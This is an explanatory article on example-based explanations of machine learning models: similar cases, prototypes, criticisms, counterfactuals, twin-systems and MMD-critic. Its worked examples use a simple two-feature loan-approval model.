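# Example-based explanations of machine learning models: similar cases, prototypes, criticisms and counterfactuals

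## How a model can be explained by showing cases

An example-based explanation explains a machine learning model's decision by showing one or more cases. A lender might show a rejected applicant a past customer with nearly the same finances whom the model also turned down, or the applicant's own form with a smaller debt and the opposite result. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines an example-based explainer as one that justifies a prediction by returning instances related to the input. Most of the subject concerns the different ways a case can be related to an input.

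People want models explained partly because some models get good results for bad reasons. Christoph Molnar gives examples in *Introduction*, the first chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning. One classifier separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. A whale detector relied on artefacts in the audio files. These flaws did not lower the models' performance on test data, so nobody could have found them from accuracy alone.

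### A loan model with two features

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as wolf or dog, or approve or refuse. It receives each input as a set of features, which are measured facts about that input. Most classifiers learn to assign classes from training data, which consists of earlier inputs labeled with their correct classes.

Take a lender with a very small classifier. It has two features, income and debt, both in thousands, and it computes

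score = income − 2 × debt

and approves any application with a score of 30 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 scores 40 − 20 = 20, and the model refuses the loan. This application is the query, the input whose decision someone wants explained.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one decision to another. For the loan model it is a straight line, income = 30 + 2 × debt. Someone without debt crosses it at an income of 30, and someone who owes 10 crosses it at 50. A reader can draw this line and see the whole model. The boundary of a neural network that classifies photographs cannot be drawn this way, because it runs through a space with thousands of dimensions. Showing cases on either side of it is one of the few ways to give a person some idea of where it lies.

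Judging how near a case is to the query requires a distance, a rule that turns two inputs into a number for how far apart they are. The most familiar is the straight-line or Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature. Suppose the lender's files hold many past applications, including these four.

| Case | Income | Debt | Score | Decision | Distance from the query |
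|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 40 | 10 | 20 | refused | 0 |
| A | 42 | 11 | 20 | refused | 2.2 |
| B | 45 | 7 | 31 | approved | 5.8 |
| C | 35 | 12 | 11 | refused | 5.4 |
| D | 90 | 35 | 20 | refused | 55.9 |

Case D looks unlike the query, but the model gives both a score of 20, and its decision depends only on the score. Larger models also convert an input into a list of internal numbers before they decide. This list, called the input's embedding, is usually long, but the loan model's embedding contains only one number, the score. The distance between the embeddings of D and the query is therefore zero, as it is for A and the query.

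So the choice of where to measure distance can determine which cases count as similar. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of methods that explain with real training examples, reports the objection that measuring on the raw inputs describes the data and gives little information about how the model works. The objection applies here because B is much closer to the query than D is by raw distance, even though D is the one the model treats identically to the query.

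### Showing cases and scoring features

For some years the more prominent way to explain a decision has been to score the features. In a linear model like the lender's, this means multiplying each feature's value by its coefficient, as Molnar explains in *Methods Overview*, another chapter of his book. The applicant's income contributes +40 and the debt −20, for a total of 20. If the average applicant earns 50 and owes 8, the average contributions are +50 and −16, for a total of 34. Compared with that average, this applicant's income lowers the score by 10 and the debt lowers it by 4. Those differences, −10 and −4, are the Shapley values of the two features, a way of dividing a prediction fairly among them. For complicated models, scores like these have to be estimated. SHAP is a method for computing Shapley values, and LIME replaces the complex model near the query with a simple one whose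 coefficients people can read.

A case contains no such division, which is a real loss of information. Case A is a complete application with a decision attached, and it shows that the model refuses at 42 and 11 as well as at 40 and 10. The reader has to compare cases to work out whether income or debt caused the refusal, and that debt counts double.

Cases are easier to check than feature scores, however. Anyone with access to the model can run case A through it and get the same refusal, whereas feature scores for a complex model come from a further model or estimate based on the first. Molnar rates counterfactuals as very useful for justifying individual decisions because they faithfully reflect the raw predictions, and considers SHAP and LIME possibly less suitable where the stakes are high.

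Cases also have to be easy to understand. A person can quickly take in a photograph, a paragraph or a loan application with two numbers. A medical record with four hundred columns is hard to take in, and showing a second one beside it explains very little unless someone first summarises both.

### Which case for which question

Someone who asks what an application is like needs its nearest neighbour, the closest stored case. The query's nearest neighbour is A, which was also refused, so the decision looks consistent. Sources differ on whether the neighbour must share the query's decision. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, counts any case with similar features as a similar example "regardless of their predictions". *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) uses the term "factual explanation" only for past cases with similar inputs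 and identical outcomes. Poché and colleagues give a practical reason for requiring the same decision. A similar case is supposed to make the user comfortable with the decision, and one with the opposite outcome makes the user less comfortable. Under *EUCA*'s definition, B could also count as both a similar example and a counterfactual example.

Someone else, perhaps an auditor, may want to know what a refused application typically looks like. A prototype, which is a case chosen or learned to stand for many others, can show this. If most refused applicants earn between 30 and 40 and owe between 10 and 14, C is a good prototype because it sits in the middle of them. But an auditor who saw C alone would wrongly suppose that the model refuses only people on low incomes, when it also refused D, with an income of 90. D is a criticism, a case that the chosen prototypes represent badly. *Examples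 are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argues that prototypes alone are rarely enough to convey a complex distribution of data, and that people form better mental models when they also see what the prototypes leave out.

The applicant is more likely to ask what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the query that the model decides differently, usually the closest such version. The model would approve the loan if the debt were 5 and the income stayed at 40, or if the income were 50 and the debt stayed the same. Either change brings the score to 30. The files already contain a related example in case B, the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the closest stored case that the model decides differently from the query.

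A semi-factual is an altered version of the input that leaves the decision unchanged, and it is expressed in English with "even if". For example, even if the applicant had earned 48, the score would have been 28 and the application would still have been refused. In their survey, Poché and colleagues define a counterfactual as the closest input with a different decision and a semi-factual as the farthest input with the same decision. Taken literally, the second definition could select a refused applicant with no income and enormous debts, and "even if you had been destitute, we would have refused you" explains nothing. They therefore add that a semi-factual should lie close to the decision boundary and in the direction of the nearest unlike neighbour.

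The legal paper, which uses the example of a driver who runs a red light and gets a fine, separates its types of explanation by relevance, with relevant facts in counterfactuals and irrelevant ones in semi-factual or factual explanations. The loan model does not fit that scheme. Income is relevant to the score, and the semi-factual with an income of 48 works because the increase is too small to change the outcome. The choice of type also affects how people interpret an explanation, as psychologists cited in the survey find that counterfactuals strengthen the causal link people see between two things and increase blame, while semi-factuals weaken both.

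Influential training examples serve a separate purpose, which is to show what past data shaped the model. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) selects them by estimating how much each contributed to a given prediction.

### Real or generated, local or global

Cases A to D are real applications that somebody submitted. The application with an income of 40 and a debt of 5 was generated by a calculation, and perhaps no such person exists. Real cases have the advantage of being plausible by definition, because plausibility is the degree to which a case resembles inputs that occur in reality. Generated cases may not be plausible. For example, an applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 5 would need to reduce the debt to −5 to get the loan. This answer is correct according to the formula but useless to a person.

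The problem is worse for images, because the method has to generate thousands of pixels that form a coherent picture. Poché and colleagues judged in 2023 that even the most recent generative methods could not consistently produce plausible images. They also noted that generating a case this way means using one model to explain another.

But a search of the files can only return applicants who are already in them. B differs from the query in both features and exceeds the threshold by a point, while the generated alternative changes only the debt. A generation method can be designed to produce sparse cases, meaning ones that differ from the query in few features, but the files may not contain a real case that is as sparse. When the files hold few cases, even the nearest approved applicant may be very different from the query.

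An explanation is local if it concerns one decision and global if it concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. Neighbours, counterfactuals and semi-factuals are local because each is defined relative to a query. Prototypes and criticisms are mostly global. However, according to the survey, most methods select prototypes without using the model. In that case, C is evidence only about who applies for loans until someone runs the model on it and looks at the result.

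### Origins in psychology and case-based reasoning

The split between neighbours and prototypes has a close, older parallel in the psychology of concepts. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and her associates argued that most natural categories have no defining features and that some members are better examples than others, as a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin. One explanation, proposed by Michael Posner and Steven Keele in 1968, was that people extract the central tendency of a category and compare new things with that prototype. In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed instead that people classify things using only stored individual examples.

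Their theory can be used to calculate numerical predictions. Each figure is coded as 1 or 0 on four traits (colour, form, size, number), and every trait on which two figures differ multiplies their similarity by a factor between 0 and 1. For example, a person has learned that 1110 and 1010 belong to category A and that 0001 and 1100 belong to category B, and now sees 1101. If every factor is one half, the new figure's similarities are 1/4 and 1/8 to the two A examples, and 1/4 and 1/2 to the two B examples. The probability of answering "B" is B's share of the total similarity, 3/4 out of 9/8, or two thirds. Most of B's share comes from the close match, 1100. Multiplication favours close matches in general. Two examples that differ from the new figure in one and three traits have a combined similarity of 5/8, while two that each differ in two traits have only 1/2.

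In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, Medin and Schaffer found that this account fitted their data better than the rival class of theories. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, researchers trained people on specific pairings of animals and scenes and expected them to rely on those memories. But a prototype model fitted best for 41 of the 71 participants, and an exemplar model for 14. People seem able to use both prototypes and exemplars, so neither can be singled out as the kind of case that suits the human mind.

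In computing, the corresponding tradition is case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by recalling a similar old one. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace it to Roger Schank's work on memory. They name Janet Kolodner's CYRUS as the first such system, a Yale program that answered questions about the travels and meetings of former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. In one of their examples, a financial consultant facing a difficult credit decision remembers a company in similar trouble and recommends refusing the loan. They describe the method as a cycle in which the system retrieves the most similar case, reuses its solution, revises that solution if a real-world test or a teacher reveals a fault, and retains whatever is likely to help next time.

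The reuse step often involves adapting the old solution, much as a valuer prices a house from comparable sales and then adjusts for the differences. *Comparables XAI* (2026) applies this practice to explaining a model's output.

A system of this kind bases its answer on the retrieved case. When cases are used to explain a neural network, they are not the basis of its answer, because the network computes its output without looking anything up. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) use the term "twin-system" for a neural network paired with a separate case-based program that explains its predictions. For example, the network predicts the price of a house, and the case-based program uses the same data and the network's weighting of the features to find similar houses with their prices. Keane and Kenny date the first true twin-systems to 1999, in work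 by a South Korean group and a parallel proposal in the United States. Their search through 1,102 papers found only 21 distinct systems.

A twin-system produces its explanation after the model has made its prediction. The explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model computes, depends on how well the borrowed weights capture the network. The method's resemblance to human reasoning also doesn't show that people understand it. Advocates of case-based reasoning say it has a "natural" transparency because experts sometimes reason from precedent too, but Keane and Kenny point out that researchers have not always tested that claim extensively with users.

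## Similar past cases as explanations

A k-nearest-neighbour explanation shows the k stored cases closest to the query, along with their decisions. The designer picks k and usually keeps it small, since few people will read twenty past loan applications to understand one decision. A program measures the distance from the query to every stored case, sorts the cases by distance and displays the k nearest.

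Which past case counts as most similar depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a small branch of the lender has only two past applications on file. P had an income of 41 and a debt of 14, which gives a score of 13, and the model refused. Q had an income of 50 and a debt of 10, scored exactly 30 and got the loan. The query is still the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10. With both features in thousands, P is √(1² + 4²) = 4.1 away and Q is 10 away, so the branch shows P, whom the model also refused.

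Now suppose a clerk records debts in hundreds. The query owes 100, P owes 140 and Q owes 100. The distance to P becomes √(1² + 40²), or about 40, while the distance to Q stays at 10. The branch now shows Q, whom the model approved. Everyone's finances and the model's decisions are unchanged, but the "similar case" now casts doubt on the refusal instead of supporting it.

The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its typical spread among applicants, which makes the units cancel. The result is still arbitrary with respect to the model, because it now depends on who else applies for loans. If incomes typically vary by 15 and debts by 5, Q is closer (0.67 against 0.80). If incomes vary by 20 and debts by 10, P is closer (0.40 against 0.50).

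### Where to measure the distance

All the distances so far use the raw inputs. For two inputs x and x′ with features numbered by i, the formula is

d(x, x′) = √ Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Raw distance doesn't depend on the model, so it describes only the data. If the lender replaced its model with a coin toss, the branch would still present the same neighbour.

One way to bring the model in is to compare embeddings. A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. Poché and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and colleagues with the suggestion of using the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. If h(x) is the list of numbers in that layer, the distance is

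d(x, x′) = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

where the double bars stand for straight-line length. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, also look for neighbours in a network's internal representations, and they use them for a second purpose. When few of the neighbours back the network's prediction, the prediction has little support in the training data and deserves less confidence. They report that confidence estimates made this way accurately identified inputs that fell outside what the model could handle.

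A second approach keeps the original features but multiplies each difference by a weight that reflects how much the feature matters to the model:

d(x, x′) = √ Σ (wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ))²

For the loan model, the natural weights are the sizes of its coefficients, 1 for income and 2 for debt. These weights also solve the units problem, because a model that receives debt in hundreds needs a coefficient of 0.2 instead of 2, and 0.2 × 40 equals 2 × 4.

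A neural network has no single coefficient for each feature, so researchers have to estimate the feature weights. The South Korean group that built the first twin-systems tried several methods. In one, as Keane and Kenny describe it, they set a feature to zero, measured how much the network's prediction changed, and averaged the change over the training data. This produces global weights, which are the same for every query. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019), a companion overview by Keane and Kenny, describes how Nugent and Cunningham in 2005 obtained local weights, which vary from query to query. They made many small variations on the query, had the network label them, fitted a linear model to those labels and used its coefficients as the weights.

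Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, compare contributions instead. In a linear model these are cᵢ = wᵢxᵢ, which gave 40 and −20 for the query. Their method, COLE (Contributions Oriented Local Explanations), looks for past cases with similar contributions:

d(x, x′) = ‖c(x) − c(x′)‖

For a neural network, COLE estimates the contributions with attribution methods, which trace an output back through the layers and divide it among the features. The resulting list of contributions is called an attribution map. In a linear model, COLE gives the same distances as the weighted formula, because wᵢxᵢ − wᵢx′ᵢ equals wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). In a neural network, the distances can differ because a feature may matter much more for one input than for another.

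Here are the distances from the query to P, Q and case D. Case D, from the earlier table, had an income of 90, a debt of 35 and the same score as the query.

| Distance measured on | P (refused) | Q (approved) | D (refused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, debt in thousands | 4.1 | 10 | 55.9 |
| Raw inputs, debt in hundreds | 40.0 | 10 | 255.0 |
| Embedding (the score) | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Weighted features, or contributions | 8.1 | 10 | 70.7 |

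D is identical to the query by its embedding and very far away by its contributions. It reaches a score of 20 as 90 − 70, while the query gets there as 40 − 20. Both distances reflect the model. The embedding captures where the calculation ends up, and the contributions capture how it got there. (A real network's last hidden layer contains many numbers, so it wouldn't lose as much information as a single score does.)

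Contributions can also come from a hidden layer. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, explain that most methods compare activations, the raw numbers in such a layer, whereas theirs first multiplies each activation by the strength of its connection to the predicted class. This removes activations that have no bearing on the prediction from the comparison. The attribution step is the weak point, since Poché and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned whether attribution methods capture a network's internal process, and that doubt also applies to COLE.

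### Testing measures of similarity

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) ran three tests on 14 similarity measures, using six datasets of images, text and tables. They repeated each test ten times with 500 test inputs.

The first test compares a trained model with an untrained one with random parameters. Each measure ranks all the training cases by similarity to a test input, once for each model. If the two rankings are much alike, the measure depends little on the model. Measures computed on raw inputs always fail because they give the same ranking for both models.

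In the second test, the top-ranked case must belong to the class that the model predicted for the input. The third test is stricter. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained models on those, and checked whether the top-ranked case came from the same original class as the input. For example, if cats and frogs were merged into one class, the top-ranked case for a cat should still be another cat.

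These are the results for five of the measures. The last two columns give the average share of inputs that passed.

| Measure | Randomized model | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, raw inputs | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Straight-line distance, last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
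| Cosine of gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The cosine measures the angle between two lists of numbers. A gradient lists how a small change to each of the model's parameters would alter its error on one case, so two cases have similar gradients if training on them would push the model in the same direction. An influence function estimates how much worse the model would do on the query if a given case had been missing from its training. Influence functions did badly here because a few training cases have enormous gradients, which made them appear relevant to almost every query. The cosine avoids this problem because it ignores the size of the gradients.

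Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients. Its 0.996 is less impressive than it looks, though, and their own analysis shows why. For logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs probabilities, the measure reduces to

cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

where r is the list of predicted probabilities minus the label, with the label written as 1 for the case's class and 0 for the others. A query has no label yet, so they use the model's own prediction. Suppose the model gives the applicant an 80% probability of refusal. Then r is (0.8 − 1, 0.2 − 0), or (−0.2, 0.2). Any past case with the label "refused" has an r′ that points the same way, so the first cosine is 1. Any approved case points the opposite way, so it is −1. The second cosine is positive for any two people with an income, because neither income nor debt can be negative. Every refused applicant therefore ranks above every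 approved one, and Q could never come first, however close it was.

So with two classes, the measure passes the same-class test largely because of how it is defined. The stricter test is better evidence, and the measure's lead on it is smaller, at 0.753 against 0.644 for raw distance. The last hidden layer scores 0.631, no better than raw distance.

Another check is to use the nearest neighbour to make the prediction and count how often it matches the network's. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, did this layer by layer with 1,000 test images from each of two standard datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, agreement rose from 96.2% in the first layer to 99.8% in the last. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it rose from 32.8% to 88.1%. They concluded that the last layer is the best place to look for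 neighbours.

Kenny and Keane's results suggest that searching on contributions works better still. On seven tabular datasets, an unweighted search agreed with the network on an average of 91.1% of test cases. The global weightings averaged 94% to 95%, Nugent and Cunningham's local method 93.3%, and the best version of COLE 99.0%. On images, a search on activations from a hidden layer agreed with the network 84.9% of the time, and COLE, using the same layer, 99.6%. In the hardest test, which used CIFAR-10 with features from a 572-layer network, agreement was 70.5% for the activation search and 98.4% for COLE.

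These figures call for some caution. Kenny and Keane first removed the training cases that the network had misclassified. They say that agreement was worse with those cases left in, although the methods ranked in roughly the same order. Where a network has a separate output for each class, COLE uses the contributions to the predicted class, so the search already uses some information about the prediction it is supposed to match. Kenny and Keane also point out that a case can agree with the prediction without being a good explanation.

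### Whether the neighbours caused the prediction

Agreement also doesn't show that the network's answer depended on the similar cases. Yadav and Chaudhuri tested for this dependence with 500 test images. For each image, they deleted its nearest neighbours from the training data, retrained the network from scratch and checked whether its answer changed.

Deleting neighbours changed the network's answer for at most 1% of the MNIST images. On CIFAR-10, deleting one neighbour changed 21.2% of the answers, and deleting twenty changed 19.5%. If the neighbours were responsible, deleting twenty should have changed more answers than deleting one. The network's error on the CIFAR-10 images even fell on average after the deletions.

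Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images contain enough information to make up for the missing ones. Alternatively, retraining may have caused most of the changes, since it can alter some of a network's answers by itself. Deleting random images would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but they report no such comparison. They also tried deleting the cases that influence functions ranked highest, and the answers changed about as often. That comparison is weak because, to save computing time, they searched only 1,000 training images for influential ones and retrained only the last layer.

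Either way, an applicant who sees P shouldn't conclude that P's refusal led to their own. The model treats the two applicants similarly, and it might well have refused this one even if P had never applied.

### Using neighbours to spot errors

Neighbours can explain a mistake well. Kenny and Keane show an image of a 6 that their network misclassified as a 0, alongside the three nearest neighbours found by COLE. All three are zeros that look like sixes, which makes the error seem reasonable. This is useful to an engineer who already knows that the image is a 6, but someone who doesn't know might be persuaded that it is a 0.

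Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested non-experts. They recruited 98 native English speakers online and showed them handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script, with a network's classification of each. Half of the 36 classifications were wrong. Participants judged whether the network was right, with three training images as the explanation for each digit. One group saw neighbours from a version of COLE, and the other saw images chosen by a new method, feature-guided neighbour selection.

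The new method first finds the regions of an image that matter for each class. It uses LIME to find regions that matter for individual images, and SAGE, a method for scoring importance across a whole dataset, to discard those that matter little for the class in general. It then builds a prototype of the class by taking the median of every pixel over all the training images in it. Finally, it ranks the training images of the predicted class by

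Σ ‖Mⱼ ⊙ (N − P_c)‖²

where N is a candidate image, P_c is the prototype and each Mⱼ is a mask that blanks out everything except one important region. The three images with the lowest totals become the explanation. The query does not appear in this formula. It affects the ranking through the class that the network assigned to it, so the images are closer to typical members of the class than to neighbours in the ordinary sense.

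Ford and Keane's measurements confirm this. The selected images were farther from the query than ordinary neighbours were (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92) and closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55).

| Result | Ordinary neighbours | Feature-guided selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong classifications (1 to 5, higher = more correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right classifications | 4.35 | 4.33 |
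| Share of accurate judgments | 65% | 70% |
| Seconds per item | 15.7 | 12.9 |

People caught errors better with the less similar images, without becoming more suspicious of correct answers. This is probably because an odd-looking query stands out next to three typical members of the class, whereas ordinary neighbours may be odd in the same way. The gain in accuracy is modest and comes from a single dataset of clean, centred digits. The two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the explanations or how much they trusted the system, so these ratings would not have revealed the improvement.

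### Does a similar case justify the decision?

Someone who sees a similar case may conclude that the model's decision on their own case is sound because the model decided the similar case the same way.

A matching case is evidence for a decision only if the search could have turned up a contrary one. Often it couldn't, or was unlikely to. Feature-guided selection searches only within the predicted class, and the cosine of gradients and COLE both favour that class, so these methods would produce a matching case even if the decision were wrong. Hanawa and colleagues defend the same-class requirement because people tend to ignore an algorithm once they think it makes errors, and a cat explained by a dog looks like an error. That is a reason to want convincing explanations, but a convincing explanation doesn't make the decision more likely to be right. To allow for contrary evidence, the small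 branch would have to show Q next to P. With a larger file, the lender could follow Papernot and McDaniel and report how many of the nearest cases support the decision.

The person also has to see the similarity that the model used. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where the person thinks the colour matters but the model relies on the shape. The applicant who looks at P will probably notice that their incomes are almost equal and conclude that an income of about 40 is too low. But P scored 7 points less than the applicant, entirely because P has more debt. According to Keane and Kenny, a neighbour can explain a prediction only if the user has enough expertise, the network is accurate, the weights reflect the network well, and the relationship between the neighbour and the query is simple enough. Marking the relevant features can help. When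 Kenny and Keane explained why a network had recognised a 4, they highlighted the gap at the top of the digit in the query and in each of its neighbours.

The earlier decision may also have been wrong. If the same model made it, citing it is circular, because the same formula refused both people and would have done so even if it were a bad one. If a human loan officer made it, the model may have learned the officer's prejudices along with their good judgment. The lender can't check the decision by seeing whether P repaid, because P never got a loan. Even so, neighbours seem to affect how people see mistakes. Keane and colleagues report that in user studies with images, such explanations improved people's perceptions of the items that the network got wrong, but did not improve their opinion of a model that made errors.

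P is a poor precedent because P owed more than the applicant, so the lender could consistently refuse P and approve the applicant. A refused applicant with an income of 44 and a debt of 8, who scores 28, would be a much better precedent. That person has a higher income and less debt than the applicant, so a lender that refused them could hardly approve the applicant, whatever distance it used to find the case. Even this precedent would only show that the lender applies its rule consistently, and the applicant may well want to know whether the rule is any good.

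## Typical cases and the cases they miss

An auditor assessing ten thousand refusals can't read a similar case for each one, and needs a short list of prototypes that represent the rest. Choosing them requires a definition of when one case represents another, and the usual definitions can lead to different prototypes even in a dataset of four people.

Suppose four applicants all earn 30 and owe 1, 2, 3 and 9. Their scores are 28, 26, 24 and 12, so the model refuses them all. Since their incomes are equal, the distance between any two applicants is the difference between their debts.

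### Three definitions of a typical case

The average debt of the four is 3.75, which none of them owes. The k-medoids method keeps to real cases. It searches for the k cases, called medoids, that make the total distance from every case to its nearest medoid as small as possible:

Σᵢ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ), taking the minimum over the medoids xⱼ

With one medoid, the applicants who owe 2 and 3 tie, because the distances from either one add up to 9. With two medoids, the best choice is the applicants who owe 2 and 9, which reduces the total to 2. Long distances have a large effect on this sum. If the fourth applicant owed 900 instead of 9, any pair of medoids that left that person out would have a total of almost 900.

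The sum takes no account of who got a loan. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, bring the classes in by drawing a ball of radius ε around each possible prototype. A prototype covers every case inside its ball. They look for the prototypes that minimise

(cases that no prototype of their own class covers) + (times a prototype covers a case of another class) + λ × (number of prototypes)

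They generally set λ to 1/n, where n is the number of cases, so that the last term only breaks ties.

Suppose a fifth applicant earns 30, owes nothing and narrowly gets the loan, and that ε is 1.5 and λ is 1/5. A "refused" prototype at 2 covers the applicants who owe 1, 2 and 3, which lowers the total by 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. One at 1 would cover two refused applicants but also the approved one, so it would lower the total by only 2 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The first prototype is therefore the applicant who owes 2. The second is the applicant who owes 9, which lowers the total by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The approved applicant gets no prototype, because a ball around 0 would also cover the refused applicant who owes 1, and the total would rise by 0.2.

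With λ this small, any isolated case becomes its own prototype, while a case on the border between two classes may have none. An auditor reading the list of prototypes would see the unusual refusal but not the borderline approval.

Finding the best cover is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large dataset. Bien and Tibshirani prefer a greedy search, which adds whichever prototype improves the total most and stops when none improves it. Exact answers may be more practical now than in 2011. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) cite speedups of a thousand to a million times since the early 2000s in a leading kind of solver for such problems, partly from better hardware.

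Bien and Tibshirani tried their method on 7,291 handwritten digits from US ZIP codes. The first 88 prototypes included sevens with and without a serif, but the method avoided sevens that looked too much like ones. There were also many more zeros than ones among the prototypes, although the data set held roughly equal numbers of each, because people write zeros in more varied ways. The number of prototypes in a class therefore reflects how varied the class is rather than how common it is.

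The third definition compares the prototypes as a group with the data as a group. It needs a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two cases. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2)

which is 1 for two equal debts, 0.61 for debts that differ by 1, 0.14 for debts that differ by 2 and practically 0 for debts that differ by 6. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures how much two samples differ, and its square combines three averages:

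MMD² = (average similarity between two data cases) − 2 × (average similarity between a data case and a prototype) + (average similarity between two prototypes)

Each average includes the similarity of a case to itself. The formula comes from expanding a squared distance. A kernel implicitly turns each case into a list of numbers, which may be infinitely long, and MMD is the straight-line distance between the average list for the data, a, and the average list for the prototypes, b. Expanding ‖a − b‖² gives a·a − 2a·b + b·b, where a·a, a·b and b·b are the three averages.

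Similarity can't fall below zero with this kernel, so an applicant who owes 900 affects MMD no more than one who owes 9. MMD is therefore much less sensitive to extreme cases than k-medoids.

### Relevance minus redundancy

Kim and colleagues built their method, MMD-critic, on this measure. The first of the three averages depends only on the data, so choosing prototypes can't change it. Minimising MMD² is therefore the same as maximising what remains with its sign reversed:

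J(S) = (2/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1/m²) Σⱼ Σₗ k(xⱼ, xₗ)

Here S is the set of m prototypes, i runs over all n cases, and j and l run over the prototypes. In reading-group slides named after the paper they discuss, *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, Jitkrittum (2017) labels the first term relevancy and the second redundancy. Prototypes score well if they resemble many cases but not one another.

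MMD-critic chooses prototypes greedily. These are the numbers for the four refused applicants.

| Debt | Average similarity to all four | J as the only prototype | J if added to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.11 | |
| 3 | 0.44 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.30 |

A single prototype's redundancy is its similarity to itself, which is 1, so its J is twice its average similarity, minus 1. The applicant who owes 2 has the highest J, which breaks the tie in k-medoids between the applicants who owe 2 and 3.

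### What the prototypes leave out

To find criticisms, Kim and colleagues use the witness function, which compares how crowded the data and the prototypes are at any point x:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, xⱼ)

The first sum runs over the data and the second over the prototypes. If f is positive, the prototypes underrepresent the cases around x, and if it is negative, they overrepresent them. The name "witness function" comes from another definition of MMD, as the largest gap between a function's average over one sample and its average over the other, among all functions that are sufficiently smooth, as measured by the kernel. The witness function, suitably scaled, is the one with this largest gap.

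With 2 as the only prototype, f is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 at 9 and 0.44 − 0.61 = −0.17 at both 1 and 3. MMD-critic excludes prototypes and selects the case where f has the largest absolute value, so its first criticism is the applicant who owes 9.

If the auditor asks for two prototypes, the greedy search adds 9, as the last column of the table shows. That applicant was a criticism and is now a prototype, though the data are the same. The best candidates for a criticism are now 1 and 3, where f is 0.13. The value has become positive because the applicant who owes 9 makes up half of the prototypes but only a quarter of the data, which leaves the other three under-represented.

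Checking all six pairs shows that 1 and 3 have exactly the same J as 2 and 9, but with 1 and 3 as the prototypes, 9 is a criticism again. The greedy search can't reach that pair because it has already chosen 2. So whether an applicant appears as typical or atypical can depend on how many prototypes someone asks for and on the order of the search. Kim and colleagues' slides list rules for choosing the number of prototypes and criticisms as future work.

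Taking the absolute value can also pick the wrong criticism. Suppose another applicant owes 2, so that the refused debts are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9, and there is again one prototype, at 2. The witness function is 0.20 at 9 and −0.36 at the second applicant who owes 2, so the top criticism by absolute size is that second applicant, who is identical to the prototype and so not a case it misses. The value there is negative because a single prototype at 2 implies that everybody owes about 2, which overstates how many do. The problem shrinks when there are enough prototypes to spread over the data, and a method that ranks by the signed value avoids it.

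Criticisms should also differ from one another, because five refusals with almost the same finances tell an auditor little more than one does. MMD-critic therefore chooses the set of criticisms C that maximises

Σ |f(x)| + log det K

where the sum runs over the cases in C, and K is the table of similarities among them. For two criticisms with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². Its logarithm is 0 if the two have nothing in common and falls without limit as they become identical.

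### How far to trust the greedy search

A greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score when an empty set scores zero, adding a case never lowers the score, and each addition raises the score by less the more cases the set already has. Jitkrittum credits this well-known guarantee to Nemhauser and colleagues (1978).

J doesn't always behave this way. The applicant who owes 9 scores −0.50 alone, which is worse than showing nobody. Jitkrittum's slides give a set of conditions that is meant to be sufficient for the guarantee. One is that no two different cases have a similarity above

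1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3)

if each case's similarity to itself is 1. For four cases the limit is 1/85, or about 0.012, and the example breaks it easily, with similarities of up to 0.61. For a hundred cases the limit is about one in a million, and for a thousand it is about one in a billion.

A designer can always meet the limit by narrowing the kernel until each case resembles only itself. But then every set of m prototypes has nearly the same J, about 2/n − 1/m, so it hardly matters which one the search returns. The condition is therefore of little use for files that anybody would want to summarise.

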